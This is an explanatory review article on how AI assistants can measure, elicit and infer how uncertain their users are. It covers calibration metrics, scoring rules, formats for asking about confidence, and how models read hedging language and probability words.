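# Assistants that ask about and track how uncertain their users are

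## What a user can be uncertain about, and how confidence is measured

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person in conversation. Most are now built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text. Most research on uncertainty in these systems concerns the model's confidence in its own answers. A smaller body of work, spread across machine learning, psychology, tutoring and medicine, studies how sure the user is of a fact, a judgement or a preference, and how an assistant could find that out and adapt its help. Human advisers do this constantly. A librarian will check the date for someone who asks "it was 1848, wasn't it?" but probably not for someone who says flatly that it was 1848.

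### Four uncertainties in one message

Suppose a user writes, "I think the visa rule changed in March, but I'm not sure, and I don't know whether I want to move at all."

The user is unsure about the date of a rule change, a fact that an official page can settle. The user is also unsure whether to move, which is a preference they can't look up and may not have formed yet. The assistant may lack good information on whether the rule changed. Because the message names no country, the assistant may also be unsure which rule the user means, even if it knows every visa rule.

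An assistant that mixes these up will give the wrong reply. If it treats the doubt about moving as a gap in knowledge, it will send an application checklist to someone who has not decided to apply. If it reads "I'm not sure" as a remark about moving, it will list reasons for and against emigrating, and the user still will not know about March. If the user has not said which country, the assistant can search for longer or run on a better model and still answer about the wrong place.

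Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a question with the same defect. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has no single answer until someone names a country. They argue that more training data cannot fix this because the missing information has to come from the user, and that the user may not have it either. Most people can say which country they mean, but fewer could name the visa category.

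Machine learning traditionally splits a model's uncertainty in two: epistemic uncertainty, which a better model would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, carve a further part out of the aleatoric half and call it specification uncertainty. It is the amount by which the best possible forecast would improve, on average, if the user's intent came to light:

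specification uncertainty = uncertainty before clarification − average uncertainty after clarification

Suppose the visa message could equally well concern either of two countries, and the assistant knows that the rule changed in March in one but not in the other. Before the assistant asks which country the user means, its best forecast that "the rule" changed is 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. The user's answer removes all of it, so the whole bit was specification uncertainty. Now suppose instead that the evidence for each country is evenly split. The forecast is 50% both before and after the question, so asking doesn't help predict whether the rule changed. The assistant should look the rule up instead, or admit that it cannot tell. An assistant can therefore reduce specification uncertainty by clarifying the request, reduce some of the rest by improving the predictor, and decline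 to answer because of what remains.

The measure picks out incomplete questions better than the alternatives. On 1,000 pairs of intact and damaged questions, Vashurin and colleagues checked how often a damaged question scored higher than an intact one, where chance is 50%. With the specification term, this happened 77% to 79% of the time across three sets of models, compared with less than 58% for the other two terms. On a second set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the specification term's result fell to between 60% and 67%. All of these terms describe the assistant's forecast, though, and none measures the user's own doubt about March or about moving.

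Without instructions to ask, models often guess at missing details. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) rewrote 142 factual questions to remove the main referent, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". Five models with downloadable weights asked for the missing detail (or, occasionally, declined to answer) on 33.7% of the rewritten questions and answered the rest. Only 5.7% of those answers stated an assumption or noted the gap, and 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the original questions. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and had set reasoning to low or off, which may have made them less likely to ask. Still, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also seldom asked a partner what an instruction referred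 to.

A model can also mistake its own view for the user's. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker believes that something is, for example, "likely", and asked what probability the speaker attaches to it. The right response depends on the phrase alone, but the six best of these 2024 models gave numbers that were on average 7 points lower when the claim was false than when it was true, a much larger gap than people showed. A later test covered 24 models, with GPT-4o and its contemporaries as the newer group. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's "I believe that…" when the belief was false, and tended to correct the user instead. Correcting a false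 belief is usually helpful, but if the assistant loses track of what the user believed, it cannot tell whether the correction will confirm a suspicion or come as a surprise.

### Calibration and discrimination

Philosophers treat belief as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the strength of a belief a credence. As a number, it is the probability a person gives to a claim being true. The visa user's credence that the rule changed in March might be 0.6. Self-confidence is the probability a person gives to their own answer being right. On a yes-or-no question, one is easy to convert to the other, so a credence of 0.3 that the rule changed in March is a self-confidence of 0.7 in the answer "no, it didn't". Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore gave participants a confidence slider that ran only from 50% to 100%,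 and told anyone who felt less than 50% sure to consider switching answers.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. A well-calibrated person who says "80%" about many answers gets 80% of them right. Someone whose confidence runs above their accuracy is overconfident, and someone whose confidence runs below it is underconfident. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort a person's N answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin m by the number of answers nₘ it holds:

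ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If a user gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, then ten at 60% and gets six right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, this figure does not show that the user errs towards overconfidence. It is also unreliable with so few answers. A perfectly calibrated person who says "90%" ten times will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance, and an assistant will rarely have even twenty checkable answers from one user on one subject.

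Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a common measure of it, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The user with twenty answers has an AUC of about 0.55, counting ties as half, where 0.5 is chance. Although this user is only mildly miscalibrated, their confidence is almost no help in deciding which of their answers to check.

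A person can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Their discrimination is perfect because the two numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, but their calibration is very poor because they are 99% confident in answers that are always wrong. An assistant that had learned this pattern could use the one-point difference to identify mistakes, while one that took the numbers at face value would never check an answer.

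Discrimination is also an imperfect measure of self-awareness, because it depends partly on skill. A person who knows immigration law has more to go on when judging their own answers than a person who is guessing, so they will separate right answers from wrong ones better even if they are no more self-aware. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, which is how good at the task an ideal judge of their own answers would have to be to produce the observed confidence ratings. They divide this by how good the person actually is (d′). A ratio of 1 means that the person used all the information they had. Servajean and Servajean ran at least ten thousand trials per task to estimate the ratio for language models, which is more than any user would be willing to complete.

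Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy given what a person stands to gain or lose, so a mismatch between confidence and accuracy is not always a defect. For example, someone whose job depends on a visa has good reason to understate how sure they are.

None of this applies to the second half of the visa message, "do I want to move?" Measuring calibration requires a correct answer to compare the user's confidence against, and this question doesn't have one.

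### One answer at a time

ECE describes a run of answers, while an assistant has to respond to the message in front of it. For single answers Ma and colleagues sort confidence into high or low and cross it with whether the answer is right, which gives four combinations. In the visa case they look like this:

| User's confidence | User's answer | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | Matched | "It changed in March", and it did |
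| High | Wrong | Overconfident | "It changed in March", and it changed in May |
| Low | Right | Underconfident | "March, I think, but I'm not sure", and it was March |
| Low | Wrong | Matched | "March, I think, but I'm not sure", and it was May |

"Matched" refers only to confidence; the user in the last row still has the wrong month. The line between high and low confidence is somewhat arbitrary, and some studies set it at the mean or the median.

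The combinations matter because confidence affects what people do with advice. Ma and colleagues asked 94 participants to judge from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When participants and the AI initially disagreed, participants made more wrong final decisions if their confidence had not matched the correctness of their first answer. Across participants, ECE correlated moderately with under-reliance, or rejecting right advice (0.404), and with over-reliance, or following wrong advice (0.343). These correlations may partly reflect skill, because people who are bad at guessing incomes will tend to have a high ECE and make more wrong final decisions whatever the AI suggests. Ma and colleagues then tested experimentally whether correcting people's confidence changes their reliance.

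### How sure the user should be

A person can accurately report a level of confidence that their evidence doesn't support. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times, yet steps back and expects the glass to give way. If she says she does not believe the skywalk is safe, she describes her state of mind correctly. But her evidence indicates that it is safe, and on the stricter view in epistemology her doubt is irrational. The paper notes that some philosophers disagree because they think the way the skywalk looks to her can reasonably sustain the doubt.

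*Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) defines a person's "false uncertainty" as P − p, where P is the probability the person gives to an outcome and p is its actual probability. A visa user who gives a claim a probability of 0.6, when the right figure is 0.95, has a false uncertainty of −0.35. This gap also affects the user's Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the claim proves true, 0 if not), so a perfect score is zero. On average this user would score 0.17, of which about 0.05 comes from the remaining chance that the claim is false and 0.12 from the gap.

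Whether a rule has changed is already settled, unlike the result of a future coin toss, so for facts like this p has to mean the credence that the evidence supports. That credence depends on whose evidence is used. A user who has read one forum post may be right to put it at 0.6, while an assistant that has the official notice can justify 0.95. The user's doubt is then reasonable but out of date, and the assistant should share the notice without suggesting that they were silly to hesitate.

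An assistant needs both numbers, because the same stated confidence can call for opposite replies. If the notice is clear, a user at 0.6 needs a reason to be surer. If two government pages contradict each other, a user at 0.6 is about as confident as they should be, and reassuring them would do harm. Even estimating P alone from a conversation is hard. Sicilia and Alikhani tested eight language models in 2024, and the models' predictions explained at most about 7% of the variation in how sure speakers were. Those tests concerned satisfaction and liking, though, where confidence is probably harder to judge than it is for a half-remembered date.

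An assistant can ask the user for the estimate (elicitation), as in "how sure are you, from 0 to 100?", or infer it from wording, voice or behaviour. In the visa message, the obvious evidence is two hedges, "I think" and "I'm not sure". The estimate then becomes part of the user model, the assistant's picture of what this person knows, believes, wants and doubts. This model may be a written note or may exist only in the network's internal activity. The assistant should update the estimate when it gets new evidence. If the user comes back having read the consulate's page, the 0.6 for March is obsolete, and the assistant can skip the explanation it would have given and explain what the new rule requires. It should record the user's doubt about moving separately, since reading the page may not have changed that doubt.

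## Asking users how sure they are

The most direct way to find out how sure the visa user is about March is to ask. The assistant can ask in several ways, which differ in how much work the user has to do and how much the assistant learns.

### Six formats

An assistant can ask for a percentage, such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the rule changed in March?" The user has to turn a vague feeling into a number, which the assistant can use in a calculation, but the number is often less precise than it looks. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people for the probability of various features of birds in photographs, and the answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. The researchers suspect that people rounded to the extremes to save effort, and that 50 was popular because it was the interface's default. An assistant that receives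 "50%" can't tell whether the user thinks the chances are even, has no idea, or never moved the slider. Having users type a number into an empty box would rule out the last possibility.

Rating confidence on a scale ("how sure are you, from 1 to 5?") takes users less thought than giving a probability, but it only tells the assistant the order of their answers. A user is surer at 4 than at 3, but a 4 does not mean 80%, and one user's 4 may be another's 3. Ratings can still predict what users will do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence 1 out of 5, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it 5. These cases came from only 27 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

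A scale with more points is not necessarily better. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that annotators labelling certainty in online moral dilemmas agreed more when they used a four-point scale than a five-point one (0.69 against 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The four points ran from "uncertain" to "certain" with no neutral middle. But people rating their own confidence may behave differently from trained annotators.

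Picking a verbal label, such as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", is easier still for the user. But the assistant then has to decide what probability the label stands for, and people mean different things by the same word. The bird photographs already had such labels from an older dataset. When Collins, Raman and colleagues varied the probability assigned to "probably", the accuracy of a model using the labels changed, sometimes dramatically. A label also doesn't show which alternatives the user considers possible. Someone who is "probably" sure that a beak is dagger-shaped may be torn between dagger-shaped and pointed but certain that it isn't rounded, or may have no idea at all. Similarly, "probably March" doesn't show whether the alternative is April or any other month.

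For dates and amounts, the assistant can ask for a range, such as the two months between which the user is 90% sure the change happened. One user might answer "February to April" and another "some time last year", and a single percentage for March would not show how much their knowledge differs. The most common mistake is giving a range too narrow for the stated certainty. An assistant can also set the range and ask how certain the user is. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did this with money by asking participants, after they chose an amount to give away, how certain they were that their best choice lay within ten cents of it.

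An assistant can use a bet to measure a user's credence without asking for a probability. It asks whether the user would rather win $10 if the rule changed in March, or win $10 if a ball drawn from a bag is red, when 70 of the 100 balls in the bag are red. Choosing the bag implies a credence below 70%, and choosing March implies one above it. The assistant varies the number of red balls until the user has no preference, and that number, as a percentage, is the user's credence. The user's dislike of risk doesn't affect the result because both prizes are the same. But the method takes several rounds, needs a real prize, and can give the wrong credence when the user has a stake in the outcome. Someone who would lose a job if the rule had changed might bet on March as insurance.

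Finally, the user can spread probabilities over several answers, such as 60% for March, 30% for April and 10% for any other month. This is the most work for the user, but it gives the assistant the most information because it includes the user's second choice as well as the first. In the bird study, people tended to skip minor possibilities, and many gave totals above 100%. Some of those totals were reasonable, since a wing can be two colours at once, but the total shouldn't exceed 100% when only one answer can be true, such as the month a rule first changed.

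### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

People can misstate how sure they are in any of these answers, for instance by claiming certainty to sound competent. Researchers who can pay or grade people can partly prevent this with a proper scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a penalty. The rule is designed so that people who want the smallest average penalty do best by reporting exactly what they believe.

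The Brier score is proper. Suppose a person believes a claim with probability p and reports r. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false, so the penalty the person should expect is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so any dishonest report increases the penalty.

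Someone who is 70% sure and reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they report 1.0, the penalty is zero when they are right and one point when they are wrong, for an expected 0.30. The honest report has the lower expected penalty because the difference between forecast and outcome is squared. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the honest report would average 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so users would do better by claiming certainty.

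The incentive to report accurately is weak when the error is small. If someone is 0.7 confident but reports 0.8, their expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.22, a difference of one cent if a full point is worth a dollar. The rule therefore discourages bluffing more than it encourages precision. The derivation also assumes that people care only about the average penalty, but someone who hates large losses will move their report towards 0.5.

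A chat user is neither paid nor scored, so none of this gives them a reason to be honest. Their main reason is that an accurate report should get them more suitable help, but wanting a particular kind of help can also lead them to misreport. A user who wants a short reply may say 100%, and one who wants the full explanation may say 20%. The Brier score is still useful for measurement. Once the official page has shown the correct month, the assistant can score the user's report, and over many reports it can learn how much to rely on that user's numbers.

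Paying people for accurate confidence reports requires questions with a right answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did not pay for them because most of the choices were partly a matter of taste, though it did pay a $0.25 bonus to participants who guessed, to within five percentage points, how other people had chosen. In the bird study, everyone received the bonus meant to encourage good predictions. Much of the evidence on confidence questions therefore comes from people who, like chat users, lost nothing by being careless.

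### Learning from people who are unsure

Machine learning researchers also ask people for probabilities to make "soft labels". An image classifier normally learns from pictures that carry one label each, whereas a soft label gives a probability for every category. Researchers used to make soft labels by counting votes, with about 51 people per picture in one well-known dataset, but voting can hide doubt. If all 51 people are 51% sure that a blurry shape is a frog and 49% sure that it is a bird, the vote for frog is unanimous.

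In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to label small, blurry photographs and say how probable their labels were. The photographs came from a set with ten categories, and earlier labelers had disagreed about most of them. Participants gave the most probable category and its probability, could add a second category with its probability, and ticked every category that the picture definitely did not show. If someone answered "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%", the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories that the person had not ruled out.

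Classifiers trained on answers from about six people per picture did roughly as well as those trained on votes from 51. Their cross-entropy, an error measure on which lower is better, was 1.37 with the six people's averaged answers and 1.33 with the votes. When training used one person's label at a time, the scores were 1.28 and 1.29, respectively. Soft labels had a larger advantage when only one person had labelled each picture. The loss on images altered to fool the classifier was then 12.6 with soft labels and 19.2 with single votes. An assistant is usually in this position because it has only one user to ask.

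Answering the full set of questions took a median of 32 seconds per picture, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote. Six people answering the questions would take 192 seconds in total, while 51 people voting would take about 92, so the method needed far fewer people but about twice the labour. The extra time may be worthwhile when the people are hard to recruit, as radiologists are, but it isn't when anyone can do the job.

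Much of the benefit may come without asking for probabilities. Collins, Bhatt and Weller also simulated people who named their top two categories without saying how likely each was, which they estimated would take 77 seconds per picture for six people. Cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full questions, each with a margin of error of 0.06. On a second test set the gap was wider (2.45 against 2.36), and they conclude that the probabilities do help. For an assistant, though, asking "March, or could it have been April?" looks like an easy substitute for asking for a percentage.

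The following year, Collins, Raman and colleagues studied what happens when a system acts on a correction from someone who is unsure. Their concept-based models identify a bird in two steps, first estimating features such as wing colour and then using them to predict the species. A person can correct a wrong feature, and the model recalculates. Designers of such systems usually assume that the person is right and certain. The researchers built an interface called UElic, in which people choose the plausible values of a feature and drag a bar to show how likely each one is. They used it to collect CUB-S, a set of 4,984 judgements covering 28 features of two birds per participant. Some features were out of sight, such as the colour of a back turned away from the camera, so the right response was to be unsure.

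In simulations, when models had been trained only on labels given with certainty, their accuracy after a correction fell as the correction became less certain. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of the lost accuracy, provided those labels weren't too vague. With real people, this training also helped but did not solve the problem. Some corrections changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one, and others changed it from right to wrong. The probabilities people gave were also too extreme on average, too low for unlikely features and too high for likely ones. Because that error is predictable, a system could learn to adjust for it.

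Wu, Li and colleagues, in *Don't waste a single annotation*, have since applied soft labels to text classifiers. Experiments on people working with AI still tend to collect less detail. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) both used five-point scales. A language model can also use an answer like "probably orange, maybe red" as written, so nobody has to assign a number to "probably" in advance, though the model still has to determine how much to trust the correction.

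### How asking changes the answer

Asking people how confident they are can change how they perform, an effect psychologists call reactivity. The evidence is mixed on whether these questions make people more or less accurate, and the effects are mostly small.

In some studies, people do better when asked how confident they are. In *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people judged which of two coloured areas was larger. Among 97 healthy participants, accuracy was 72.0% without confidence ratings and 74.9% with them. Accuracy barely changed among 94 patients with depression, although the ratings slowed both groups down. In *Metacognitive Monitoring Predicts and Enhances Emotion Management Knowledge* (Leckie, MacCann and Double, 2026), 100 people who rated their confidence scored an average of 10.96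 on an 18-question test about handling emotional situations, compared with 10.33 for 100 people who didn't. Asking people how likely they think they are to remember something also improves their memory, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations across the 175 experiments in the meta-analysis *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?*

The largest and longest of the classroom-style tests found no effect of confidence ratings on children's scores. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?*, followed 795 schoolchildren in China for three years and had a third of the classes rate their confidence after every test question. Those children averaged 62.7 in Chinese and 44.1 in mathematics, compared with 62.0 and 45.0 for the others. The result did not depend on how self-confident a child was.

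*Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) found that the effect of asking people how confident they were depended on their self-confidence. On a test of abstract reasoning, asking "how confident are you that you answered the previous item correctly?" had no average effect on performance. But in one experiment it helped people who had predicted a high score, and in another it hurt people who had predicted a low one. A question about whether two squares were the same colour had much the same effect when it contained the word "confident", so the word itself may remind people of what they think of their own ability. Asking "how likely is it" showed no such pattern, although the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

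Double and Birney also measured discrimination, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. The "likely" wording scored 0.44, lower than the 0.68 for the "confident" wording. A designer may therefore have to choose between a question that disturbs the user less and one that gives a more informative answer.

Rating confidence affects opinions differently from factual estimates. *Rating our certainty* (Double, Pinkus and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 200 people each, in which half the participants rated their confidence after every response. Those participants gave more extreme ratings of how much they liked paintings and how far they agreed with general statements about life, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. When they guessed a painting's date, their answers were less extreme by a similar amount, but not reliably more accurate. The p-values in these three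 experiments and in Leckie and colleagues' study all lie between 0.039 and 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, so any of the effects could shrink or vanish in a larger sample. If the effects hold up, asking the visa user to rate how sure they are about moving could strengthen a leaning they were still examining.

Asking people how confident they are can also reduce how much they gain from revising their answers. Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz (2025) found this effect on simple perceptual and memory tasks in *Reporting Confidence Reduces the Benefits of Response Revisions*. Double, Pinkus and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who rated their confidence in every answer later judged their overall performance more by their predictions and less by how they had actually done. These findings are some reason for an assistant to ask sparingly when it is trying to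 change a user's mind with good evidence.

Most of these experiments asked participants to rate their confidence after every item, often dozens of times. A rating given after an answer can affect that answer only if the person expects to be asked for it, so the effects build up over a series. A user who is asked once in a chat has much less exposure to the question than these participants had.

### When and how often to ask

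The user should settle on an answer before rating how sure they are. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), students judged which of two squares held more dots. They were right 79.2% of the time when they only chose a side, 71.3% when they chose and rated their confidence in one step, from options such as "maybe left" and "definitely left", and 79.8% when the rating was a separate question after the choice. The result may not carry over to questions such as the date of a visa, but asking the two questions separately takes little extra effort.

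The assistant should also ask users how sure they are before it gives its own answer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more confidence in themselves over a task than people who received none. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that this effect could last after people stopped using the AI. A rating given after the reply therefore reflects both the user's original confidence and the assistant's influence. It is still useful for checking whether an explanation worked, especially when compared with a rating from before the reply.

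It is unclear how often chat users will tolerate being asked how sure they are. The Chinese schoolchildren rated between 77 and 85 answers in a day without losing marks, but they were supervised in a classroom and couldn't leave as a chat user can. Double, Pinkus and colleagues say fatigue or irritation may have caused their own results, and suggest that future work compare constant with occasional prompts. Until someone does that with assistants, it is sensible to ask only when the answer would change the reply. For example, the question wastes users' time if someone who is 60% sure and someone who is 95% sure would get the same link to the consulate's page.

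A badly worded question for the visa user would be "How confident are you about this?", placed under the assistant's reply with a slider that starts at 50%. "This" could mean the month, the move or the assistant's answer. Users' confidence in the assistant's answer should not be confused with confidence in their own, because in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* different ways of displaying a model's uncertainty changed people's confidence in their own answers without measurably changing their confidence in the model's. The reply has also already influenced the user by the time they see the question, and a user who doesn't bother to move the slider gives the same response as one who thinks the chances are even.

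A better version is "You said March. Before I check, how likely do you think it is that the rule changed in March, from 0 to 100%? A rough number is fine, or you can skip this." This question is about one claim, comes before the assistant's answer and has no default. It also avoids the word "confident", though this may make the number less informative. If the user types 60, the assistant can ask which other month it might have been.

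## Inferring uncertainty from what users write

Users often reveal how sure they are before an assistant asks, as the visa user does, and the assistant can estimate their uncertainty from their wording without interrupting them. But people choose their words for many reasons besides doubt, so this estimate is usually rougher than a direct answer.

### Five cues and their other meanings

| Cue | Example | If the user is unsure | If the user is sure |
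|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think it changed in March" | They half remember the date | They are being polite, or always talk this way |
| Modal verb | "It might have been March" | Other months seem possible to them | They are correcting the assistant gently |
| Tag question | "It changed in March, didn't it?" | They want confirmation | They want the assistant to concede the point |
| Self-correction | "March, no, April" | They are wavering between two months | They made a slip and fixed it |
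| Question in place of a statement | "Did it change in March?" | They have no idea | They are testing the assistant |

In speech, pitch and pauses help a listener choose between these readings, but a typed message has neither. A user can also delete a false start before sending, so a message without self-corrections is only weak evidence that the user was sure.

Linguists have documented several reasons people hedge besides being unsure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reviews research showing that people hedge more when they address someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher, and when they discuss serious consequences, such as a bad financial decision. Hedging also limits the blame if the speaker is wrong. Strong wording can make users seem more certain than they are, because people use it to persuade. For example, a user who wants the assistant to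 hurry up with an application may say "I'm sure it changed in March" when their only evidence is one forum post.

Researchers classify "I think" differently depending on what they are studying. A scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) counts it as a sign that the speaker is open to other views, while *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) treats hedging in general as a way to avoid imposing on the listener. Assuming politeness by default is also risky. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed a model's explanations of why remarks were polite and found that it often gave too much weight to "I think", "maybe" and "could you".

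How often people hedge also depends on habit and culture. Japanese speakers often end a sentence with *to omou*, "I think", to soften an opinion they hold firmly, and a user who translates the phrase literally will sound less sure in English than they are. An assistant needs to know how much more often a user hedges when unsure than when sure, and it doesn't know this for a new user. Suppose one user writes "I think" in 80% of the statements they are unsure of and 20% of those they are sure of, while another writes it in 90% and 85%. If both are unsure half the time, there is an 80% chance that the first user is unsure when they write "I think", but only a 51% chance for the second.

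The simplest software for finding hedges makes no such distinctions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words from a short list that includes "might", "may", "perhaps" and "unclear", and skips a match if a negative word appears within the three words before it. The list suits the paper's purpose of analysing explanations written by models, but it would miss every hedge in the visa message because "I think", "not sure" and "don't know" are not on it. The program would also skip "might" in "No, it might have been April" because of the "No", and would count the month of May as a hedge unless it distinguished capital letters. A language model can avoid these mistakes by using the whole sentence, but it still has to estimate how much doubt the sentence expresses.

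### From words to numbers

People can disagree widely about what probability words mean. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Numbers are clearer, though people generally treat multiples of five as approximate. A user who says "65%" may mean roughly two thirds, while one who says "52%" seems to have calculated it.

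In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested how four chatbots interpret ten probability terms. They sent 800 simulated patient questions to each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in March 2025, asking what terms such as "rare" meant. They varied how serious the illness was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

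Most replies contained no number. GPT-4o and Gemini gave none in about 93% of replies, Grok in 76% and Claude in 31%. A serious illness multiplied the odds of getting no number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. Anxious wording also made replies 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Earlier research found that patients generally want numbers, but those who sounded anxious were less likely to get them.

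Jackson and colleagues then required a single number. The table gives the results for mild illnesses and calm wording, next to averages from a meta-analysis of how people interpret the same terms.

| Term | People | Average of four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 4% | 2–6% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 12% | 10–15% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 19% | 18–21% |
| Possible | 43% | 30% | 14–56% |
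| Common | 59% | 36% | 17–66% |
| Very common | 60% | 65% | 42–80% |
| Probable | 70% | 70% | 63–75% |
| Likely | 72% | 69% | 67–74% |
| Usual | 75% | 42% | 15–53% |
| Very likely | 84% | 82% | 77–90% |

The models' numbers were close to people's, and to one another's, for "unlikely", "probable", "likely" and "very likely", but differed widely for "possible", "common" and "usual". For 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term, the number changed significantly with how severe the illness was or how anxious the wording was.

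Some of that change may be reasonable. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Listeners seem to allow for speakers softening bad news. It is harder to justify a different number just because the user's wording is anxious, since a frightened user who writes "it's probably nothing" may mean the same by "probably" as a calm one.

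The right number also depends on who chose the word. European drug labels call a side effect "common" if it affects 1% to 10% of patients, a range below all four models' figures. The assistant should use that range if a patient is quoting the leaflet, but the lay average of 59% is a better guess if the patient is describing what they expect to happen.

Newer models still interpret "possible" as more likely than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the probability behind each of eleven expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% compared with 37% for people. Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but did not remove the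 upward shift.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B, a small model, missed by 27.7, which is worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50. A model can be consistent and still misjudge what a particular user means. Belem and colleagues found that models' numbers for a given expression can vary much less than people's, so a model that reads "possible" consistently may miss differences in what users mean by it.

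Real messages often contain several hedges. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists average human probabilities for 115 expressions, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". When a text contains more than one, the researchers average the values, because earlier research suggests that listeners do the same. They built the table to study models' confidence in their own answers. If an assistant averaged all the hedges in the visa message this way, the doubt about moving would affect the estimate for March. The assistant would first have to work out which hedge belongs to which claim.

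Duan and colleagues also fitted a new value for each expression, based on how often a model's answers containing it were right. An assistant could do the same with a user's answers, so that if seven out of ten beginning with "I think" turned out right, "I think" would get a value of 0.7. That would help the assistant decide which answers to check, but it measures the user's accuracy rather than how uncertain they felt. A user who felt certain all ten times would get the same 0.7 as one who had been guessing.

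A model can also learn to score whole sentences. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate how confident sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. It was typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. But language models had written the sentences, and the researchers kept only about a quarter of the ratings, those close to the average for each level of confidence. Readers of ordinary messages would probably disagree more. None of these studies compared how sure a writer sounded with how sure the writer was.

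### Predicting how sure a speaker is

Sicilia and Alikhani came closer to that comparison in 2024, using three collections of conversations. In the first, pairs of people bargained over camping supplies, then rated their satisfaction with the deal from 1 to 5. In the second, strangers got to know each other by video and privately rated, from 1 to 7, how much they liked their partner and how much they thought their partner liked them. In the third, customers made hotel and restaurant bookings with a person who played an automated system, and crowdworkers later rated how satisfied each customer seemed.

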